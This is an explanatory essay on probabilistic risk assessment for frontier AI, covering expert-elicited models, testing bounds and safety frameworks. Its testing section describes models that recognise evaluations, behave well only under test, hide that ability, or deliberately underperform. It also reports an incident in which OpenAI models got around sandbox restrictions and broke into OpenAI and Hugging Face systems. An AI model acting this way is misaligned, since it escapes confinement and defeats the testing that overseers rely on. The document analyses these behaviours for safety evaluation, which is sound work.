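A factor with a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40 has a mean of 13.5. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates. If they kept 10 as the most likely value but gave a range of 5 to 15, the mean would fall to 10. If the means of all four factors in a model fell in this proportion, the expected loss would drop by 70%, even though the most likely values stayed the same.

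The researchers also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in risk by comparing the logarithms of the increases. In the invented example above, the three factors that rose 1.5 times would each account for 29% of the change, and damage for 13%. The largest contributor varied across the nine real models, but it was never the number of attempts. All four factors contributed to the uncertainty in total risk to a similar degree, so better data on just one would leave the total very uncertain.

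Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger victims. The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of this. In the electricity pair, more capable AI attracted more attackers to the large network, but successful attacks increased more on the small one.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet. They assume, among other simplifications, that attackers can get around every safeguard and that defenders do not improve their security in response to AI. Both assumptions raise the estimates. They published the figures largely so that other experts could say which ones they thought were wrong.

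### Estimates in bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, put more effort into finding hazards and less into precise numbers. Since nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, the researchers start from a taxonomy of the system's "aspects", in four groups:

- capabilities, such as writing software
- domain knowledge, such as how a water treatment plant works
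- affordances, meaning what the system can reach or use, such as the internet
- impact domains, the parts of society or the natural world that it could harm

Assessors work through the groups and ask what harm each aspect could cause, alone or with others. They consider cases where the AI is very good at something and cases where it is not good enough. They then trace pathways forwards from the AI to possible harms. For example, they might ask what a system that can write software and use the internet could do to a water plant. They also work backwards from a harm, such as a city losing its water supply, and ask what an AI would need to cause it.

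For each pathway, assessors choose a likelihood band and a severity band and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card of risk levels. Murray and colleagues call this search systematic but warn that it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. By contrast, SaferAI chose only nine scenarios, which leaves out a great deal.

Each band spans roughly a factor of ten or more, which Wisakanto and colleagues think is as much precision as anyone can defend for events that have never happened. According to Murray and colleagues, the framework estimates likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the AI has a capability, that someone misuses the capability if the AI has it, and that the misuse causes harm. It then combines likelihood with severity in a ten-level risk matrix.

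The final rating is therefore very similar to one from a matrix with numbered axes and has some of the same defects. Suppose assessors put the three probabilities at 10–100%, 1–10% and 0.1–1%. Their product is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. If the harm would be 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, the expected number of deaths is between 0.01 and 100. A range this wide may accurately reflect what the assessors know, but it is a severe case of range compression.

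The framework improves on an ordinary matrix mainly through the work assessors do before rating a risk. They have to look for hazards beyond the familiar ones and leave a record that a reviewer can challenge. Filling in the bands without this work would produce little more than a matrix. If better evidence appears for one of the three probabilities, assessors can also narrow that range and recalculate the rest.

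### The chance of crossing a threshold

Some of the workshop's organisers had earlier proposed a third approach, which estimates the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat will cross a stated risk threshold. Jackson and colleagues write that crossing the threshold could trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

The approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each cause to the things it affects. Each item has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. In a tiny invented network, the chance that AI-enabled attacks cause over $1 billion of damage in a year depends on whether a new model can find serious software flaws and on whether companies fix such flaws quickly:

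| | Companies fix flaws quickly | Companies fix flaws slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Model can find serious flaws** | 2% | 10% |
| **Model cannot** | 0.5% | 2% |

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the model can find serious flaws and a 50% chance that companies fix them quickly. The overall probability of crossing the $1 billion threshold is then about 3.2%. If tests show that the model can find such flaws, the probability rises to 6%. If the developer could also ensure that companies fixed them quickly, it would fall to 2%. A regulator with a limit of 5% would intervene only in the second case.

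SaferAI also represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks, but these mostly follow one attack from start to finish, while the threshold network covers the wider system, including defences. The threshold network's main practical problem is size. An item with two yes-or-no causes needs a table of four probabilities, but an item with ten needs 1,024, and experts would have to supply most of them. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it has trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

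### Asking a panel directly

Forecasters can also estimate the probability of harm without building a model of how it would happen. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the general public in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

The institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If the risk were constant, the experts' median would amount to about 4% per year.

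It also asked about a far worse outcome, in which AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended on how fast AI improves before 2030:

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These forecasts cover all the AI in the world, so they are of little help in estimating how much risk one new model would add. They also do not break the risk into steps, so a developer cannot use them to work out what a particular safeguard would achieve. They are most useful as a rough check on detailed models.

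People can soon check the panel's 2026 forecasts of cybercrime losses against FBI figures, though reported losses are only part of the total. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. For 2031, the predictions were $46 billion and $70 billion.

### Unsolved problems

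The workshop participants discussed several weaknesses that affect most of these models. One is that the parameters depend on each other, but most current models treat them as independent. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could be related, which is ten pairs for five parameters and forty-five for ten.

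SaferAI's method deals with part of this problem by taking all the values in its simulation from one expert at a time. This avoids mixing different people's answers, which almost halved the average risk in Bates's survey. But an expert who overestimates AI at one step may well do so at every step, and drawing each value separately from that expert's ranges doesn't account for this. Estimating all forty-five relationships would require many more judgements, each with its own uncertainty, which is a good reason to keep models small.

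Missing scenarios are harder to deal with. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. That is true only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high, and SaferAI's assumptions about safeguards and defenders could make them too high. Multiplying a current attack rate by an increase due to AI also fails for entirely new kinds of attack. If amateurs never attack uranium processing plants today, the starting figure is zero, and any multiple of it is still zero.

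The models also describe only one point in time. Attackers and defenders change their methods over time, and sometimes within a single attack. For example, the ransomware group Cl0p used to both encrypt and steal files, but now increasingly just steals them. Modellers could include these reactions, which would require many more parameters, or keep the models simple and update them often. The participants mostly favoured updating when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, but doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

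Finally, there are almost no outcomes to compare the models with. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that people most want to predict have not happened. Even for ordinary cybercrime, estimating what criminals could do without AI will become harder as more of them use it. Researchers can test parts of a model, for instance by giving some novice hackers an AI and comparing their success with that of novices without one. They can also check whether a conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the inputs, though a model can pass that check and still be wrong.

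Jackson and colleagues reply that several imperfect models may still agree on which safeguard helps most. Suppose two models give these invented results:

| | Expected annual loss | Saved by fixing flaws faster | Saved by blocking suspicious users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $100 million | $40 million | $25 million |
| Model 2 | $2 billion | $900 million | $300 million |

The total losses differ by a factor of 20, but fixing flaws faster ranks first in both models. If the two safeguards cost the same, a developer can choose between them without knowing which model is more accurate. But if fixing flaws faster costs $200 million per year, it is worth the money only under the second model.

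The workshop paper compares this approach to weather forecasting, where combining several models gives better predictions than relying on one. But forecasters weight each model by how well it has predicted past weather, and AI risk models have no such record. Agreement between AI risk models is also weak evidence if they share experts, test scores or assumptions, since they may then make the same mistakes. Research groups could make agreement more informative by working separately and using different evidence.

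## How much safety testing is enough?

Researchers have almost no AI catastrophes to check their risk models against, but a developer can produce some evidence by testing an AI system before release. The best possible result is that nothing goes wrong in any test.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose evaluators give a model n requests and it never fails. If it really fails on a proportion p of requests, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, and at some value of p the chance falls to 5%. That value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

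p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new operations. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can claim only that the complication rate is probably below 3%. For an AI model with a billion uses, the rule gives:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed in a billion uses |
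|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

To show that a model will fail no more than about once in its whole period of use, a developer needs to run three times as many trials as there will be uses, without a failure. One failure in 3 million trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in a million to about 1.6 in a million. If the developer then retrains the model to remove the fault, the result is a slightly different model, so the earlier trials count only if the retraining changed nothing else that matters.

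Reactor analysts apply the same arithmetic to computer simulations. In a Monte Carlo simulation with 59 runs, the chance that all the results fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So if the highest temperature in the 59 runs is below the safety limit, the analysts can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of cases would exceed that limit. *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification* (Yu, Zhang and Labeau, 2026) used 59 runs for each of three arrangements of emergency pumps to find which inputs mattered most after a small pipe break.

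By itself, a 5% bound would be far too weak for a reactor, but it applies only once a pipe has broken and certain pumps have failed. In later simulations by Yu and colleagues, the reactor exceeded the temperature limit about one time in six with the weakest arrangement of pumps. The chance of being left with that arrangement was 0.12%, so the overall chance of exceeding the limit after a break was about 0.02%. An AI developer could combine modest test results in the same way if it knew how often the dangerous circumstances arise.

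The trials must also be independent. Suppose evaluators send a model 300 harmful requests, 10,000 times each, and it always refuses. After 3 million trials, they know a great deal about those requests. But they have sampled only 300, so the model could still answer up to 1% of similar requests.

### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago, when software began to take over flight controls. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, which is close to the aviation limit described earlier. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. The expected time to see just one failure depends on how many copies the engineers test at once:

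| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 100 | 11,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by removing bugs, recording how quickly the failure rate fell, and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a real program. Removing six bugs had cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. On that trend, engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and the last bug alone would have taken 340,000 years to appear.

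Another approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output, but this helps less if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. For very reliable software, testing cannot show whether failures are independent, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

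Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. It must already have run for a billion hours without a failure to have a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

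An observer with good reason to trust the program can claim more, but nearly all the extra confidence comes from that prior trust. Littlewood and Strigini show that to claim, after a thousand hours of testing, that a program will typically run for a million hours before failing, someone must essentially believe it beforehand. A developer might base such a belief on its past record. If the developer starts with no opinion about how reliable its methods are, and they work n times out of n, the probability that they will work next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight safe models in a row, the probability that the ninth will be safe is 90%, assuming it is no different in kind from the others.

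AI developers can test faster than aircraft engineers because they can run many copies of a language model at once, so 3 million trials are feasible. Butler and Finelli noted that testing becomes much quicker if a system handles few inputs in use and can process them rapidly in tests. But people use language models billions of times a day, and a person or another model has to judge whether each test answer is harmful.

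Littlewood and Strigini advised designing systems so that nobody has to rely on software being almost perfect. British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. Anyone who needs a lower failure rate has to add a separate safety mechanism. The AI equivalent would be a filter, monitor or access limit that still works when the model misbehaves.

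### Forecasting from a small test

Evaluators can learn more from a test if they record how close each query came to producing harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, most of them at Anthropic) measures this with an "elicitation probability", the share of a model's replies to a given query that would show the harmful behaviour. A query that the model has refused every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Researchers can sometimes calculate this probability directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply.

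The next step is to see how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the sample gets larger. Suppose that the top 1% of queries in a test have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. (These figures are invented.) The tenfold step from 1 in 100 queries to 1 in 1,000 has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. Jones and colleagues found that this factor often stays roughly the same from one tenfold step to the next, as the statistical theory of extreme values suggests it should. The forecast therefore continues the pattern:

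| Riskiest query among | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | −1.19 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test. They can then use the line to estimate the worst query to expect in a larger deployment, or the chance that at least one use out of many will cause harm. That chance can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

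To test the method, researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

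A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is a test that found nothing. But the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very poor. The researchers also mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability that a model gives any useful instructions. Their largest extrapolations covered a factor of about 1,000, while going from a thousand queries to a billion requires a factor of a million.

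Later work has made the individual probabilities cheaper to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed why one reply per query is not enough. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Three of the results were:

| Model | Harmful answer in a single reply | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 replies |
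|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% of requests | 74.0% of requests |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sending every request 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, then corrected for the change. If the unsafe version gives 250 harmful answers in 500 trials, and each is 5,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, the original's probability of a harmful answer is about 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 ordinary trials, the evaluators would probably see no harmful answers, and the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.6%, which is 60 times that estimate.

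The method gave answers similar to those from brute-force sampling, using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. It requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has but most outside testers do not. It could also miss a kind of harm that the original model sometimes causes but the unsafe version hardly ever does.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's replies. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, generates variations of them, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth each time, three rounds lead to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The researchers used as few as 200 trials to estimate how often models write extremely long answers. However, the prompts come from a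 mathematical procedure that does not imitate real users, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in use. The results are better suited to comparing models.

### When tests do not resemble use

All these calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of what will happen after release. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A bound based on one set of wordings may therefore be badly wrong for another.

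Attackers make the problem worse because they look for the queries that work. Suppose one query in 10 million always defeats a model's safeguards. Evaluators who run 3 million random trials will probably miss it, and their bound of one in a million will be correct for random queries. But once an attacker finds and publishes the query, it will work for everyone. An attacker can also keep trying until an unlikely attempt succeeds. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, so their accuracy figures do not cover this case.

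Evaluators learn more about a safeguard's resistance to attackers by measuring how long it withstands a skilled team trying to break it, as in the earlier filter example. But the result depends on the team's skill, and attackers may have longer to try.

A model that recognises tests creates a different statistical problem. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, and it detects a proportion r of them. Only the remaining trials reveal how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound becomes

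3 / ((1 − r) × n).

With 3 million clean trials, this gives:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Informative trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 90% | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 0 | No bound |

Evaluators could try to estimate r by mixing tests with real conversations and asking the model which are which. That would measure whether the model can tell them apart when asked, but it might not reveal whether the model does so unprompted, and a model could hide its ability by giving wrong answers. The share may also be highest in the tests that matter most, since a scenario that offers an AI an easy chance to do something terrible can look contrived.

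Developers will rarely be sure that a model behaves differently in tests, but even a small chance that it does limits what they can learn from testing. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model recognises every test and would fail once in 1,000 real uses. Clean tests cannot reduce that 1%, because such a model would pass them all. The expected failure rate is therefore at least 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, however many trials the model passes. This is ten times the bound that 3 million clean trials appear to give.

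Data from real use avoid much of this difficulty. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from records of past use, running small trial releases, and updating the forecasts while a model is in service. If a developer gives a limited group access and monitors 3 million uses without finding a failure, the bound is again one in a million for similar users. If the monitor would detect only half of failures, the bound is two in a million. A limited release exposes people to the risk, so it makes sense only for harms that the developer could stop or repair in time.

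### When another test is worth its cost

As with the family of curves earlier, a developer that wants to minimise expected harm needs the average estimate of the failure rate rather than an upper bound. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, illustrate the difference with a new chemical that radiologists inject to make images clearer. The old chemical caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. The new one had caused none in 167 patients, so the upper bound on its reaction rate was 3/167, or 1.8%.

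A hospital that used 1.8% would keep the old chemical. But if doctors had expected the new one to be about as safe as the old, with a 95% chance of being no more than five times as risky, their average estimate after 167 clean results would be 0.022%. In that case, a hospital using the cautious-looking bound would keep patients on the more dangerous chemical. The estimate depends heavily on the doctors' initial beliefs, which Winkler and colleagues recommend stating openly.

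A developer first has to estimate how likely its model is to have a serious fault. It can then calculate the value of information, which is how much a decision is expected to improve if the developer obtains evidence before making it. A test is worth running if this value exceeds the cost of the test.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault, the figure that Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give a developer after eight safe models. Releasing the model gains $100 million if it is sound and loses $2 billion if it is faulty. Each test costs $5 million, detects 90% of faults, and never raises a false alarm. The tests are independent, and the developer orders them all in advance.

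Without any tests, releasing the model has an expected value of

0.9 × $100 million − 0.1 × $2 billion = −$110 million,

so the developer should hold it back, which is worth nothing. With tests, it releases the model only if all of them are clean. A sound model always passes, so the expected gain is always 0.9 × $100 million = $90 million. From this the developer subtracts the cost of the tests and the expected loss from a fault that they all miss:

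| Tests | Chance that a fault exists and every test misses it | Expected loss | Cost of tests | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $20 million | $5 million | $65 million |
| 2 | 0.1% | $2 million | $10 million | **$78 million** |
| 3 | 0.01% | $0.2 million | $15 million | $74.8 million |

The best number of tests is two. Even a perfect test would be worth only $90 million here, the most the developer can gain by knowing the truth.

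The developer could also order the tests one at a time and decide after each result whether to order another. After one clean test, the chance of a fault is 1.1%. A second test would cost $5 million and have a 90% chance of detecting a fault if there is one, so it would prevent an expected loss of about $20 million. After two clean tests, the chance of a fault is 0.11%, and a third test would prevent an expected loss of only about $2 million. The developer would therefore stop testing and release the model once the next test would cost more than the expected loss it would prevent.

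The best number of tests does not depend strongly on the starting estimate. If the chance of a fault is 1% instead of 10%, one test is best, and if it is 30%, three are very slightly better than two. The quality of the tests matters more. If each test detects only half of all faults, five tests are best, and the net value falls to about $59 million.

Now suppose a fault would cause a loss of $2 trillion. After three clean tests, the remaining chance of a fault is about 1 in 9,000, which is still too high to make releasing the model worthwhile. The net value is $50 million with four tests, $63 million with five, and $59.8 million with six, so five is best. Making the loss a thousand times larger adds only three tests, because each clean test reduces the remaining risk by a factor of about ten.

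Few companies could pay for a $2 trillion loss, though. If the developer counted only the first $2 billion, which it would have to pay itself, it would stop after two tests. Its release plan would then cost everyone else about $2 billion in expectation, for an expected gain of $90 million. A regulator would have to either make the developer count the whole loss or set the amount of testing itself.

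### Tests with a shared blind spot

The calculations so far assume that each test has a 90% chance of catching a fault the previous test missed. If every test misses the same 10% of faults, further tests catch nothing new. The net values of one, two and three tests are then $65 million, $60 million and $55 million, so the developer should stop after one. If the possible loss is $2 trillion, it should not release the model on the basis of these tests, however many it runs.

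Different evaluators can share blind spots, for example if the model recognises when it is being tested or if none of them has thought of a particular kind of attack. Using different evaluators may therefore help less than expected. In the experiment with 27 programs, separate teams still made mistakes on the same inputs.

Even small blind spots in testing can determine whether a model is worth releasing. In the $2 trillion case, release can be worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 in 2,200 faults would escape every test. The developer could check this by planting faults in copies of the model and seeing whether its tests find them. To show it with 95% confidence under the 3/n rule, the tests would have to find all of about 6,700 planted faults, and those faults would have to be as hard to find as real ones.

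Money is better spent on a different kind of test than on repeating the same one. After one clean test with a blind spot that repeat runs would share, the chance of a fault is 1.1%. In the $2 billion case, a new kind of test that detected only half of the remaining faults would reduce the expected loss by about $11 million, more than twice its $5 million cost, while another run of the old test would not reduce it at all. If the old test examined only a model's answers, the new one might examine its internal activity.

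### The same decision in a matrix

Suppose the developer uses the matrix for the hacking hazard from the start, reading its likelihood bands as the chance that a fault exists. Losses of $2 billion and $2 trillion both count as "Catastrophic". With independent tests, the ratings change as follows:

| Clean tests | Chance of a fault | Rating for either loss | Best action if the loss is $2 billion | Best action if it is $2 trillion |
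|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | High | Test | Test |
| 1 | 1.1% | High | Test again | Test again |
| 2 | 0.11% | Medium | Release | Test again |
| 5 | 0.00011% | Medium | Release | Release |

If company policy allows release at "Medium", the developer will stop after two tests. That happens to be right for the $2 billion loss. For the $2 trillion loss, releasing at that point would have an expected cost of about $2.2 billion and an expected gain of about $100 million. If the policy requires "Low", the developer will never release the model, because this matrix rates a catastrophic hazard at least "Medium" no matter how many tests come back clean.

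The developer also cannot use the ratings to decide whether a third test is worth buying. That depends on the cost of the test, the share of faults it detects, whether it misses the same faults as the other tests, and what the company would gain from release, none of which appears in the matrix. If the likelihood bands are defined only in words, assessors cannot work out how many clean tests should move a fault from "possible" to "unlikely".

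Besides screening hazards at the start, the developer can use a similar table to record a rule it has calculated elsewhere. In this example, it should stop testing and release the model once the chance of a fault is below about 1 in 360 if the fault would cause a $2 billion loss, or 1 in 360,000 if it would cause a $2 trillion loss. A manager could look up these limits as easily as a colour in a risk matrix. The limits depend on the tests' cost and accuracy, so the developer would have to recalculate them whenever either changed.

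## Could a probabilistic assessment justify releasing a frontier model?

A developer could carry out a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of its model and draw an exceedance curve. A regulator could then set a risk threshold and allow the release if the curve stayed below it, much as the Corps of Engineers judges dams. People disagree about whether this could work for frontier AI, and several proposals give the risk estimate a smaller role in the decision.

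### What the numbers would add

A numerical estimate shows how much the result depends on each assumption. Suppose a developer assumes that its filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, but outside testers find it stops only 80%. Four times as many dangerous requests get through as the developer assumed, so the expected harm from them is about four times as high. If the developer had written only that the filter makes misuse "unlikely", it would be unclear whether the test result should change that rating.

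Numbers also allow comparisons between industries. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch an assessment in which an AI system must have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, uses the example of a 1% limit per month on the existential risk from each company. Put on a yearly basis, these limits and two mentioned earlier are:

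| Source | Event | Limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| US Army Corps of Engineers | An existing dam fails and kills 1,000 or more people | 1 in 1 million |
| Buhl and colleagues (illustration) | An AI system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Stuart Russell | A company loses control of AI | 1 in 100 million |
| AI Futures Project (example) | A company's AI irreversibly takes over | About 11% |

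The last two limits concern similar events but differ by a factor of more than 10 million. If both proposals had only said to keep the risk "low", readers could not have seen this difference. Russell was describing a risk that society could accept, while AI Futures Project was asking what the United States could achieve if other countries did not regulate AI adequately. The group calls its limit enormously high in one sense. If three companies each ran a 1% risk per month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%.

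A calculation can show assessors where they disagree. Suppose one reviewer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 5%. Both think there is a 20% chance that the model has the necessary ability. If it does, the first puts the yearly chance that attackers succeed at 0.5%, and the second puts it at 25%. They should therefore study attackers instead of running more capability tests. According to Jackson and colleagues, most research on catastrophic AI risk expresses uncertainty through narrative or alternative scenarios, which makes such a disagreement harder to locate.

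People can also score probabilities once they know what happened. Suppose one assessor gives each of 20 unrelated security incidents a 5% chance, another gives each a 30% chance, and six occur. The second assessor expected six. If the first assessor's probabilities were right, six or more would occur only about once in 3,000 times. An assessor who had called each incident "unlikely" could claim to have been right whatever happened.

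### The demand for a total

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, criticizes the lack of numbers in the safety frameworks of five AI companies, the latest from March 2025. It found that none stated how much risk would be acceptable after safeguards, or set out a process for estimating it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the paper in a series whose authors speak only for themselves.

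They argue that the wording of the frameworks hides this gap. Google DeepMind, for example, says its safeguards are for models that "pose" severe risks, but it can only apply them to models it *believes* pose such risks, and its tests may miss some. They want companies to estimate the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous ability, failing to detect it, or failing to provide adequate safeguards against it.

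The clearest example Collman and his co-authors give is an AI that is extremely good at persuading people. In its framework, Anthropic acknowledged this risk but left it out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. It also promised to make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any substantial threat. Collman and his co-authors reply that ignorance is no reason to leave a risk out of the total, though they say Anthropic could justify the omission by showing that the risk was below some stated percentage. They want each company to publish estimates for every source of risk, including unknown ones, and to defend the sum, largely so that critics can challenge the numbers.

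Companies have since revised several of these frameworks, but Anthropic still rates risks as "low" or "very low" without giving probabilities, so this part of the criticism stands. The authors also predict that honest estimates would show continued development to be reckless. They think that, with current understanding, disaster is the most likely result of building an AI far more capable than people. That is also a claim about probability, and the companies could fairly ask how the authors reached it.

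### How small a probability can anyone claim?

Adding a figure for unknown risks limits how safe any system can appear. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the risk was tiny. But an argument can rest on a false theory, apply a sound theory through a poor model, or contain a mistake in the calculation. If A means that the analysis is sound and X is the disaster, then

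P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The total is

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk. Almost all of it comes from the chance of error. Refining the analysis until it gives one in a trillion would leave the total at about one in a million.

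If the same analysis had given a risk of 1 in 100, the chance of error would hardly matter. The argument is therefore strongest against claims of extreme safety. It also requires an estimate of the risk if the analysis is wrong, and that estimate may be little better than a guess. A second analysis can help if its errors are independent of the first's. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of both being wrong would be only 1 in 1,000,000.

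The chance that an AI risk model is wrong is much higher than 1 in 1,000. If that chance were 1 in 10, and the yearly risk when the model is wrong were 1 in 100, the total yearly risk would be at least 1 in 1,000, whatever the model's estimate. A developer could not then honestly claim to meet any of the first three limits in the table above.

### The Hugging Face incident

A real incident can test whether assessors had listed the right dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around internet restrictions during internal cybersecurity tests. They broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

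OpenAI had identified the elements of this incident before it happened. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company tracked cybersecurity ability, for which it had established tests and safeguards. It put "undermining safeguards" and "long-range autonomy" in a separate group of research categories. These did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, one of which was that a risk must be measurable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also published before the incident, covers some internal uses where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

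However, the published categories did not connect the steps of this incident into a scenario or include estimates of how often they might occur. An event tree would have started with a security test, followed a model past the restrictions, and ended with damage to another company. OpenAI could have had a fuller list internally, but outsiders could not check it. At best, the published categories partly pass the test of completeness.

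The general idea of an AI escaping confinement was decades old, so people could have imagined this event. OpenAI had noticed this kind of danger but was still working out how to measure it. Any framework that waits for good measurements will tend to leave out the least understood dangers, which is the mistake MIRI researchers saw in Anthropic's treatment of persuasion. A PRA could have included the escape scenario with a very wide range of probabilities.

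Including the scenario would not have guaranteed a good estimate of its probability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the incident showed why developers should not rely only on sandboxes, the closed environments in which they run models. Analysts who trusted the sandbox would have given the scenario too low a probability. An assessment that covered only the release might have left it out, since the harm happened during testing.

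One incident cannot show what share of future incidents a list would cover. A vague category is also easy to match to an event afterwards. A fairer test would require developers to publish specific scenarios in advance, along with rules for deciding whether an incident matches one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

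### Other objections

Even a good list goes out of date when attackers respond to it. A hacker may attack a plant because its pumps share a power supply, whereas that weakness doesn't make an earthquake more likely. Collman and colleagues warn that defending against 99% of possible attacks may stop only 1% of attackers, because the others will find the gap. A model could also make its release look safer than it is by deliberately doing badly on tests. Jackson and colleagues note that PRA assumes analysts can identify most kinds of failure in advance, an assumption that holds better for engineered parts than for a general-purpose model in open-ended use.

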